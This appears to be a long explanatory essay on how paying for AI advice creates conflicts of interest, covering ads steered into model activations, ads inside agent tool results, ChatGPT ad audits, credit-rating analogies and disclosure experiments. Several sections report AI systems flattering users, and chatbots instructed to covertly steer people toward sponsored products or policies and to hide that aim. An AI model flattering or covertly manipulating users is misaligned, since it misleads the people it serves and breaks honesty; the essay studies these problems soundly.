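3. **Selling the amplification.** Each advertiser sees a menu of prices for amplifying different numbers of neurons, and picks the option with the largest expected profit.

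Suppose that amplifying 50 neurons raises the chance of a click by 5 percentage points and costs $0.12 per answer, while amplifying 200 raises it by 8 points and costs $0.26. A hotel that values a click at $4 expects to gain 0.05 × $4 − $0.12 = $0.08 from the smaller option and 0.08 × $4 − $0.26 = $0.06 from the larger, so it buys the smaller. A hotel that values a click at $6 expects to gain $0.18 from the smaller and $0.22 from the larger, so it buys the larger.

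Yun and colleagues found that the neurons associated with different brands barely overlap, so the platform can amplify one brand with little effect on another. They also set prices to maximise a combination of revenue and answer quality, which makes the amplification that most damages answers expensive.

This protects users only to the extent that the measure of quality is accurate. Another AI model scores how helpful, coherent and responsive the answer is. A fluent answer that recommends the second-best hotel could score well, because the scoring model may not have the information needed to identify the best one.

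AI models can also be poor judges of how people react to ads. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models by having them compare pairs of answers with the same ad in different places. Even the most consistent models changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the two answers were shown in the opposite order. The model that Yun and colleagues use may do better, because it scores answers instead of comparing pairs and is given examples that people have scored.

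No documented product uses any of these designs. If one did sell advertisers the amplification of certain neurons, users would see ordinary text with no ad in it, and the model's instructions would look normal too. The provider could still measure the effect easily by asking the same question with the amplification turned off.

### Ads in the tools that agents use

An AI agent looking for a mattress may call outside tools, such as a shop's product search. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to send requests to other software and read the results. Whoever runs a tool can put ads in its results. Those ads then become part of the material the model uses to write its answer, even if the assistant's provider carries no advertising.

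In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues measured how common advertising was on MCP servers. They tried 332,130 public addresses, found 101,363 working servers, and sent test queries to tools that only look up information. They found evidence of advertising on 579 servers (0.57 percent), and 226 of those returned ads in response to the queries. Of 122,656 software packages that people install on their own computers, only 52 served ads.

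The true numbers are probably higher, because almost 160,000 addresses required a login and the researchers asked each tool only a few questions. A count of servers also doesn't measure how many people see the ads, since one popular shopping tool may have more users than thousands of obscure ones.

The companies that run the tools inserted at least 54 percent of these ads themselves, and the source of most of the rest was unknown. The researchers found 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents and chatbots, but only ten servers whose public descriptions mentioned one.

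Most of the operators' ads were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if someone buys. These links may be attached to products the tool would have listed anyway. Sponsored items that the operator adds to the results are more worrying because they can change which products the agent considers, but the study found only 197 of them, on nine servers.

Many tools matched their ads to the query. Repeating the same question returned almost the same ads, with an average overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept the subject but changed the purpose, for example by asking to buy something online, the overlap fell by 0.40.

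Only 9.3 percent of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 65 percent of the links hid their destination. Operators may have a reason to leave labels off, because a label could cost them their commission. In experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues cite, agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored".

The study tracked the ads only until they reached the agent. It doesn't show whether the ads changed the agent's recommendations or whether the agent told its user about them.

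### What outsiders have found in ChatGPT

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, the first academic study of real ads in ChatGPT, came out in August and looked mainly at who sees the ads. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), who wrote it with Ro Encarnación, discussed its findings for the Brookings Institution in October in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*.

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers created 91 accounts for invented people of different incomes and races. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers.

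Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98. If that held across a $50,000 gap, the richer account's odds would be about 36 percent of the poorer account's (0.98⁵⁰). The study found no significant link with race, but the researchers warn that their sample was too small to settle the matter.

They couldn't tell why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted poorer users, or the accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a way to separate such explanations. An AI model operates pairs of accounts that differ in only one attribute. It uses both accounts in the same way, so any oddities in the model's behaviour should cancel out when the accounts are compared.

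A larger study by the marketing software company SE Ranking compared ChatGPT's ads with its answers. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that ChatGPT showed an ad on 12,974 of 50,006 commercial prompts sent from the United States on July 23, always below the answer. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) describes an earlier count by another marketing company, which found ads on about 13 percent of responses. The two companies used different prompts, so the difference doesn't prove that ads became more common.

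When an ad appeared, the answer mentioned the advertiser in only 4.4 percent of cases and cited its website in 3.6 percent. We would expect much higher figures if buying an ad also bought a place in the answer. They can't rule out a small effect, though, because some of these companies would have appeared in the answers without advertising, and the study did not measure how often.

The overlap was greater in Google's AI Mode, which cited the advertiser's website in 11.5 percent of cases. That doesn't show that Google's advertisers buy citations, because a company that sells what the user is looking for is more likely both to advertise and to deserve a citation.

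Deda's figures are less reassuring about OpenAI's promise to keep ads away from sensitive topics. ChatGPT showed ads on 28.7 percent of healthcare prompts and 28.8 percent of those on news and politics. These were commercial prompts, and many in the news category asked about newspaper subscriptions, so OpenAI might not count all of them as sensitive. But the healthcare rate was more than ten times the rate in Google's AI Mode for the same prompts.

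About one ad in seven was no closer to the user's question than an ad picked at random. Someone looking for a dating app, for example, saw an ad for a clothing retailer. This poor matching fits OpenAI's account that its ad system works separately from the answer.

Ads used to appear only below ChatGPT's answers, but in October OpenAI confirmed that it was also testing them while ChatGPT processes a prompt (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). An ad seen while waiting could affect how someone reads the answer, even if the model was given no information about the ad. Ai and colleagues found that people tended to like an answer less when its ad was easier to notice, so OpenAI has to weigh advertisers' wish for attention against users' annoyance.

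Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* describes "rampant speculation" among users who think they have seen paid placements in ChatGPT's responses. An honest system could easily give them that impression. In about 580 of Deda's conversations, the answer mentioned a company whose ad appeared just below it.

An advertiser could test without OpenAI's help whether its ads affect ChatGPT's answers, by turning the ads on and off at random and recording how often ChatGPT recommends the company. SE Ranking ran its own ads for about two weeks but reported only how many people saw them, clicked and signed up.

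### How many answers an audit needs

To test whether Alba's advertising affects an assistant's answers, an auditor can compare a group of answers with the campaign on and a group with it off, as in the earlier loan example. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the share of answers that recommend Alba with the campaign off and p₂ is the share with it on. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the campaign has no effect. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size.

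The auditor needs about 1,090 answers in each group to detect a rise from 20 to 25 percent, and about 25,600 to detect a rise from 20 to 21 percent. An effect one fifth as large needs more than twenty times as many answers because the number required is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

Bias in only some of the answers is harder to find. If the campaign raises Alba's rate by 5 percentage points on one question in ten and has no effect on the others, Alba's average rate rises by half a point, and the auditor needs about 101,000 answers per group. The auditor would need fewer answers if it separately tested the questions where Alba and a rival are almost equally good.

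Testing many companies also produces false alarms. Deda counted 1,159 advertisers in ChatGPT. If none of them had any influence, separate tests at the 5 percent level would flag about 58 of them. One simple correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of tests. That raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 4.09, so detecting a rise from 20 to 25 percent would take about 3,400 answers per group.

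The formula assumes that the answers are independent and differ only in whether the campaign is on. Asking one question a thousand times measures the effect on that question alone, so the auditor should vary the wording and the kind of user. The auditor should also collect both groups of answers over the same days, in case the provider updates the model halfway through.

### When the whole model may be biased

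Comparing answers with the campaign on and off can't reveal a bias that the model has already learned, because the bias is present in both groups. Suppose the assistant recommends Alba 25 percent of the time, but would do so only 20 percent of the time if its provider had never trained it on revenue. The auditor finds 25 percent in both groups and estimates the influence as zero. Collecting more answers would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

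The auditor could compare the assistant with another company's, perhaps one without ads, but the two models would also differ in their training data, search tools and much else. If one recommended Alba 5 percentage points more often, advertising would be only one of many possible reasons.

The best comparison is with a copy of the same model trained without the revenue signal, which only the provider can supply. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights makes a related point, that users can't check for subtle favouritism without access to OpenAI's training data or its fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts a model's behaviour. An auditor would need several kinds of internal records:

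- **Training goals and data:** what the company rewarded the model for, and whether the data included clicks, purchases, advertising income or time spent in the app.
- **Saved versions of the model:** copies from before and after each stage of training that used such data.
- **Product experiments:** the versions the company tested, including those it rejected, and the measures it used to choose between them.
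- **Search and tool records:** how the system ranked sources and chose tools, and any payments connected with those choices.

The product experiments matter because a company that chooses between versions by their advertising income may still have spotless training records.

With saved versions of the model, the auditor could run the same two-group test on it before and after a stage of training. That stage probably changed other things too, so a rise in Alba's rate might have a cause other than revenue. Repeating the stage without the revenue data would better isolate its effect, but the provider is unlikely to pay for that voluntarily. If revenue has influenced the provider's choices from the beginning, there may be no unaffected version to test, and the auditor would have to rely mainly on records of how the provider made those choices.

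## Whether payment by users makes advice honest

Refusing advertisers' money would spare auditors this work, but the advice will be honest only if users' payments don't bias it in another way. Credit ratings offer the best evidence on this, because researchers can compare investor-paid Egan-Jones with S&P, Moody's and Fitch.

### Egan-Jones compared with S&P and Fitch

Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found no overall advantage for either investor-paid or issuer-paid ratings. They compared corporate bond ratings from Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with those from three issuer-paid agencies, one pair at a time. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict, with similar or lower accuracy. If payment by issuers were the main problem with credit ratings, Egan-Jones should have been stricter and more accurate than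 its issuer-paid rivals.

A stricter rating agency is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 companies default. A strict agency had rated 200 of the companies as junk, including 18 of the 20 that defaulted, so its hit rate is 90 percent. The other 182 were among the 980 survivors, so its false alarm rate is about 19 percent. A more lenient agency had given junk ratings to only 14 of the defaulters (70 percent) and about 10 percent of the survivors. An investor could reasonably prefer either agency. Klement's *Are issuer paid ratings really better* looks at both rates for S&P and Egan-Jones and calls the comparison "very lopsided".

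Egan-Jones did differ in other ways. It changed its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but it was also more likely to reverse a change. A trader might welcome the early warnings, but a pension fund that sold a bond after a downgrade might resent seeing the rating recover. Markets reacted more strongly to rating changes by the issuer-paid agencies than to those by Egan-Jones, perhaps because investors thought them more informative or because regulations forced some investors to trade.

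This comparison covers only four companies, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. S&P is far larger than Egan-Jones and can get private information from the issuers that pay it, which may explain its greater accuracy. The results for Fitch are more informative, because Fitch also charges issuers and did no better than Egan-Jones. Knowing who pays an agency evidently isn't enough to predict how good its ratings are.

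### What the disagreements reveal

S&P could be more accurate on average and still favour the issuers that matter most to it. Badoer and colleagues looked at companies that S&P rated more favourably than Egan-Jones did. These companies had weaker finances than others with the same S&P rating, and they defaulted more often. Companies that Egan-Jones rated more favourably had default rates no different from those on which the agencies agreed. Egan-Jones's lower ratings therefore contained information that S&P's ratings lacked.

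Honest analysts can disagree, so Badoer and colleagues also checked whether the disagreements matched S&P's financial incentives. S&P was more likely to give the higher rating when a company issued bonds often, and so brought in more fees, or was close to the boundary between junk and investment grade. Their best test used mergers and closures of brokerage firms, which left some companies with fewer stock analysts following them. S&P became more likely to overrate those companies than similar companies whose coverage had not changed. The mergers and closures had little to do with the companies' ability to repay, but they made inflated ratings harder to spot.

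Bond buyers noticed and demanded higher yields where S&P's rating was more favourable than Egan-Jones's. The higher yields also hurt sound companies. Suppose four in five companies with such a rating deserve to borrow at 4 percent, and the fifth should pay 6 percent. Investors who can't tell them apart will charge them all about 4.4 percent. Some companies with favourable S&P ratings borrowed instead from lenders who could examine them more closely, such as banks.

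An investor-paid agency can therefore be useful as a second opinion even if its ratings are less accurate. It may also change what companies reveal. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* finds that managers volunteered more bad news after Egan-Jones began rating their companies, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings.

### Why an investor may want an inflated rating

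An investor who only wants to avoid losses has no use for an inflated rating, but an insurance company may, because regulators use ratings to decide how much capital it must hold against its bonds. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) lists the capital charges for American insurers as 0.4 percent of the investment for bonds rated A− or better, 1.3 percent for the BBB grades and 4.6 percent for the BB grades.

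When agencies disagreed about a bond, the insurer's capital requirement was based on the lower rating if there were two and the second lowest if there were three or more. If Moody's rated a $10 million holding in the BB range and S&P rated it in the BBB range, the lower rating applied and the insurer needed $460,000 of capital. If Egan-Jones then added a BBB rating, the second lowest of the three was BBB, and the requirement fell by $330,000 to $130,000 even though the bond was no safer.

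An insurer in this position would most like generous ratings for bonds that pay high yields. Fazeli tested whether Egan-Jones gave them, using 768 ratings from 2013 to 2015 of recently issued bonds. He sorted bonds in the same regulatory category by how much more they paid than government debt, and controlled for the issuers' finances. The odds of a better rating from Egan-Jones were about 2.8 times as high for the highest-yielding quarter as for the lowest. A high yield usually means investors see more risk, so we would expect those bonds to get worse ratings. Moody's ratings showed no such pattern.

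The estimate's margin of error runs from almost no difference to about eight times the odds. Fazeli also didn't know which clients held the bonds, so he had to use the bonds' yields to infer what clients wanted. He cites a study by Bruno and colleagues that found no material change in Egan-Jones's quality after the SEC recognised it in 2007, when its ratings became more useful to regulated investors. But that study mostly measured how quickly and evenly Egan-Jones responded to news, and an agency could do well on both while rating high-yielding bonds too generously.

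### Clients' positions and large clients

Investors may also want a rating that suits a bet they have already made. A client with a long position owns the security and gains if its price rises, while one with a short position gains if it falls. In 2013 the SEC settled charges that Egan-Jones had made false statements when registering. Egan-Jones had said it didn't know whether its subscribers held long or short positions. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, Egan-Jones staff knew some clients' positions, and Sean Egan, the firm's founder and main analyst, received this information at least three times. That doesn't show he changed a rating because of it.

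The case prompted Tang, Peytcheva and Li to run an experiment in which graduate business students played the analysts. Each student saw a rating model's output for two companies, one safer and one riskier, and learned whether an important client was long or short. Students gave higher ratings when the client was long than when it was short. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated. Professional analysts might be less biased than students, or more biased because their jobs depend on the client.

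An agency with many small subscribers has some protection from pressure, because their positions differ and none of them can do it much harm by leaving. One large client removes that protection, so American rules bar a recognised agency from rating at the request of anyone who supplied 10 percent or more of its revenue in the previous year. In 2022 the SEC found that Egan-Jones had broken this rule and that sales considerations had influenced Egan when he helped decide a client's rating in 2019. Egan-Jones paid a $1.7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

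In March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones from the rule for an insurance company that had asked for many ratings. Egan-Jones had told the SEC that the request was unusual and unlikely to recur. It criticised the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). The SEC was concerned partly because much of Egan-Jones's business is now private ratings, which usually go only to the client. Other investors can't question a rating they never see, so the scrutiny that reduced bias in the experiment is missing.

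The private business is also large for the size of the firm. Egan-Jones said it rated more than 3,000 private credit deals in 2025 with about 20 analysts, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026). That is about 150 deals per analyst, or three a week. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Whistleblower Builds Private-Credit Rater of His Own* (2025) reports that a former chief risk officer alleges the firm pressed analysts to alter ratings to win clients, which the firm denies.

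These recent troubles are only partly evidence about payment by users. Egan-Jones says that it is mainly investors who pay for its ratings, but the SEC quotes its website as offering private ratings to institutions "seeking to raise capital", whose interests are closer to an issuer's. An agency can serve both kinds of client and have the conflicts of interest that come with each.

### Subscribers who want to hear yes

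People who subscribe to an AI assistant rarely have capital rules to satisfy, but they too may want something other than the truth. Someone who asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant may be hoping for a yes. Unlike an insurer, which can pass some of the risk of an inflated rating on to its policyholders, they would lose their own money if the restaurant failed, but they may still prefer an assistant that encourages them.

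OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, before ChatGPT had any ads, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was so eager to agree that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in small trials liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company went ahead.

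Most ChatGPT users paid nothing, so this doesn't show that subscriptions cause flattery. But a company that depends on subscriptions has good reason to pursue the same approval. Suppose subscribers pay $20 a month and 95 percent of them renew each month. The average subscriber stays for 1/0.05 = 20 months and pays $400. If a more flattering model raises renewals to 96 percent, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and pays $500, which is 25 percent more.

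People seem to reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. They also became more certain that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it.

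A company can resist this pressure. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent on prompts designed to provoke them, but conceded that reducing flattery can also reduce satisfaction. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch but soon restored it for paying subscribers after complaints. Many of them may have missed its warmth rather than its flattery, but a company that depends on their fees has to take the complaints seriously either way. These measurements come from models more than a year old, so they are better evidence of what users reward than of how much today's assistants flatter.

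Providers of AI assistants should gain least from flattery where users soon find out whether the advice was right. A programmer whose assistant praises broken code will discover the fault when the program crashes, but someone whose assistant tells them they are right in a quarrel may never find out if it was wrong.

### Charging by the month or by the amount of work

With a flat monthly fee, each answer costs the provider money and brings in no extra revenue. The provider therefore has a reason to give short answers or use a cheaper model, especially for subscribers who ask many questions. Metered charging reverses the incentive. Businesses that build on a model usually pay by the token, so the provider earns more when the model writes more, reasons for longer or repeats a check.

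A model might repair a fault in a program using 200,000 tokens, or 600,000 if it rereads the whole program first. At $10 per million tokens, the repair costs $2 or $6. The extra $4 may prevent a second fault, or it may buy nothing. A customer who can't judge the repair can't tell which, much like a driver whose mechanic recommends new brakes.

Large customers can protect themselves. A software company with thousands of faults to repair could assign them at random to two providers, then compare the bills and the number of repairs that lasted. If the test exposed padded work, the provider could lose a valuable contract. An individual with one fault can't run that test. Anthropic charges in both ways, so it has both incentives. For now, the worry about padded work rests on the incentive, not on evidence that a provider has trained a model to pad its work.

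### When the person asking is not the one who pays

The phrase "payment by users" can also obscure the fact that the person using an assistant may not be the one paying for it. For example, an employee might ask her company's assistant whether she is owed overtime. Her employer pays for the assistant, writes its instructions and would have to pay the overtime. The provider may take no money from advertisers, but a party with a stake in the answer is still paying for the advice, much as an issuer pays for its rating.

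If the same employee asks the assistant how to merge two spreadsheets, her employer wants what she wants. Whether the operator's payment creates a conflict therefore depends on the question, and you can't tell from the contract between provider and operator. She may also trust the assistant's answer about overtime more because its earlier answers were good.

Competition between providers won't necessarily help the employee, because her employer chose the assistant and she can't switch. Providers compete for the employer's business, so if one trained its model to refuse instructions that would mislead employees, an employer that wanted those instructions followed could switch to another.

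### Which conflicts remain

Payment by users removes a conflict of interest, and the evidence on S&P suggests that this conflict biases advice. But the payer's other interests remain, and some ways of charging add new ones.

| Who pays | Conflict removed | Conflict left or created |
|---|---|---|
| Investors subscribing to ratings | Issuers can't punish a strict agency by withholding fees | Clients may want ratings that suit their positions or reduce their capital charges |
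| A person paying a flat fee for an assistant | The provider doesn't need advertisers or merchants | Flattery, and answers that are too short or too cheap |
| A person or business paying by the token | The same | More work than the task needs |
| An operator paying for an assistant that others use | The provider doesn't need advertisers | The operator may gain from misleading the person who asks |

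The case for payment by users is therefore strongest when the person paying is also the one harmed by bad advice and can eventually recognise it. A subscriber choosing headphones comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. For the restaurant investment, an auditor could ask an ad-free assistant for advice twice, once as someone hoping to hear yes and once as someone looking for a reason to say no, and see whether the advice changes.

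## Whether disclosure protects users

Every way of paying for advice leaves some conflicts of interest, so a common remedy is to tell users about them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, and that some consist of nothing else. Experiments suggest that disclosure protects people less than we might expect, and that how much it protects them depends largely on what the notice contains.

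### How knowing about payment could help or hurt

In theory, people who know that an adviser gains from a sale will discount the advice. Suppose a salesperson claims a mattress will last 15 years, when it will last 10. If you know the salesperson wants to sell it, you might knock off five years and get the right answer. In the model in *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021), buyers even treat a failure to disclose as a bad sign and become less likely to buy.

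Users can't easily tell how much to discount advice, though, because that depends on how far the adviser will distort it for money. People also struggle to disregard a number once they have seen it, which psychologists call anchoring. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a study in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low, and it strongly influenced their estimates. Warning them that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up, or down, made no significant difference.

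Disclosure can also make the advice worse. An adviser who expects people to discount a claim may exaggerate it more, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Loewenstein and colleagues call the first effect strategic exaggeration and the second moral licensing. Suppose a shop exaggerates how long a mattress will last by claiming 15 years. If a disclosure notice leads the shop to claim 22 and you subtract only five, you will expect 17 years, which is further from the truth than the original claim.

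### An experiment with jars of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away and guessed its value. They could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators written suggestions.

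One group of advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and the estimators knew this. The other group earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Half of the advisers in this second group had their pay arrangement disclosed in a note in large bold type below each suggestion.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
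|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict strayed from the advice by only about $2.50 more than those who didn't. Their errors were larger by a statistically significant amount. Their earnings also fell, but the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052), so the evidence that disclosure cost them money is weaker.

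The jars held $18.16 on average and most people underestimated the amount, so the inflated suggestions happened to pull guesses towards the truth. The average guess under disclosure was only two cents off, but individual guesses were still worse, apparently because they were more scattered. Some estimators may have discounted the advice heavily and others hardly at all.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a second experiment, in which estimators guessed the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which people could judge better. According to Cain's dissertation, 261 people took part, and each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, so advisers had some reason to protect their reputations. Estimators who learned of the conflict of interest discounted the advice significantly, which tended to improve their guesses. They still earned less than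 estimators who weren't told, because advisers gave worse advice when the conflict was disclosed.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers recommended one of two dice games, one clearly better than the other. When advisers who stood to gain recommended the worse game, 52 percent of people followed the advice without disclosure and 81 percent with it. People who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable refusing to help the adviser or seeming to accuse the adviser of corruption. This problem could be smaller with AI assistants, because turning one down may be less awkward.

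### When disclosure helps

*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated and extended the 2005 study. It found that disclosure could help when the adviser knew only a little more than the person advised, but could hurt when the adviser knew much more. Disclosure could also hurt when an adviser with a conflict gave honest advice, because people then discounted advice they should have followed.

Robertson found that disclosure improved people's decisions when they could also turn to an unbiased adviser, although people were poor judges of when they needed one. A second opinion from another AI assistant costs little, but it may not be enough to protect users. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave proper weight to a second opinion only when they received both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and saw advice that was clearly biased.

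A study by Church and Kuang suggests that disclosure works better when people can punish biased advisers, and one by Koch and Schmidt suggests that many rounds of feedback can teach people how to respond. Loewenstein and colleagues, who cite both studies, doubt that punishment or feedback would help much in practice, because bias is usually hard to spot and people get few chances to learn. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That would depend on clients eventually finding out whose advice was good.

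Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments favouring disclosure are often unrealistic. In their view, disclosure works best in the laboratory when it makes unusually clear that the adviser is lying. A doctor with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe in the treatment, so a patient told of the conflict can't tell how much it matters. An AI assistant may be closer to the laboratory case, because its operator can tell it explicitly, in written instructions, what to sell.

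### Labels on advertisements in chatbot replies

Even before chatbots, people often failed to recognise advertising that looked like ordinary content. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) cites a study of 800 adults in which only 9 percent recognised ads written to resemble news articles.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, found a similar problem in an early test of ads woven into a chatbot's replies. Their 179 participants used a chatbot without ads, one with unlabelled ads, or one with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply that contained an ad. About half of the people in the labelled group said they hadn't noticed the link, and only a handful clicked it. More people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them, so letting users ask for an explanation in the conversation might work better than a link.

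Tang and colleagues found that people rated chatbot replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies with no ads. Labelling the ads made people trust the chatbot less and find it more intrusive. The study did not measure whether the label changed what people chose.

### Choosing a book with a persuasive assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did measure choices in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book, but because of a logistical problem the researchers later paid them its price instead. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others.

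Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books first. The rest talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one chat group, the assistant also put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three chat groups, it had instructions to persuade people to pick a sponsored book.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in detecting promotion |
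|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with persuasion that the model tried to hide | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had ignored the promotion, about 20 percent would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference by itself, but persuasion more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The five models were about equally persuasive.

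The warning and labels lowered the rate at which people chose sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one, so they may still have had an effect. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart, so a small difference between the people recruited could have affected the result. Even a 12-point reduction would have left people choosing sponsored books more than twice as often as expected by chance.

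Accuracy here is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. When the assistant persuaded openly but without labels, only 22.3 percent of participants noticed any bias. Those who did were right about the books roughly 80 percent of the time, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious at all. Telling the model to hide its intent made the steering harder to notice but roughly halved its effect above chance, so hiding the persuasion reduced sponsored sales more than labelling it did.

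After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let people choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen the labels all along. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

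These results don't show that the labels on ChatGPT's ads are useless. OpenAI puts those ads below the answer and says they don't influence it, whereas Salvi's assistant argued for the sponsored books itself. Readers also seem to prefer that separation once they know about the ad. When Ai and colleagues compared ads in different positions, adding a "Sponsored" label shifted people's preference towards ads at the end of the answer.

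### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

A different kind of notice had a much larger effect in a political experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 British adults for their views on one of 60 policies, then had them talk to a chatbot that argued for it. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

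One group saw no notice. Another saw a card, and then a banner throughout the chat, saying they were talking to an AI. The last group saw the same card with an added warning that "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." This version of the card also named the policy, the methods the chatbot would use and its actual instructions, including the one to hide its aim. Everyone who saw a card had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds.

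Without a notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people they were talking to an AI made no meaningful difference, and support rose by 13.1 points. Showing people the AI's aim and instructions cut the rise to 6.3 points. People in that group argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative.

The notice about AI probably failed because people already knew they had been talking to a chatbot. At least 98 percent of participants in every group knew this, even without a notice. Such a notice may matter more when people can't tell that they are talking to an AI. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites an earlier sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which revealing that the seller was an AI cut purchases by more than 79 percent.

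Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the longer notice only as a whole, so they can't say whether its effect came mostly from the stated aim, the methods or the instruction to hide the aim. They also chose policies on which chatbots had been persuasive before. Some participants may have been reluctant to report a change of mind just after reading that the chatbot was meant to change their minds. Still, the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

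### Why the two experiments may differ

Salvi's labels removed about 14 percent of the effect above chance, or about 30 percent at the favourable end of the margin of error. The political notice removed about half. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large probably isn't just luck.

The most obvious explanation is that the notices left too much out. Salvi's participants knew that the chatbot would promote some books, and which ones, but they didn't see its instructions to persuade. Much of the persuasion also lay in how the assistant described the other books, often flatly or with caveats. The "Sponsored" label marked only the promoted books, so it didn't warn people that the assistant was underselling the rest. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the assistant did this more.

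Some evidence suggests that a more explicit notice could also affect purchases. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a study by Farmer and Harding, who found that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products recommended by AI, compared with those recommended by a human.

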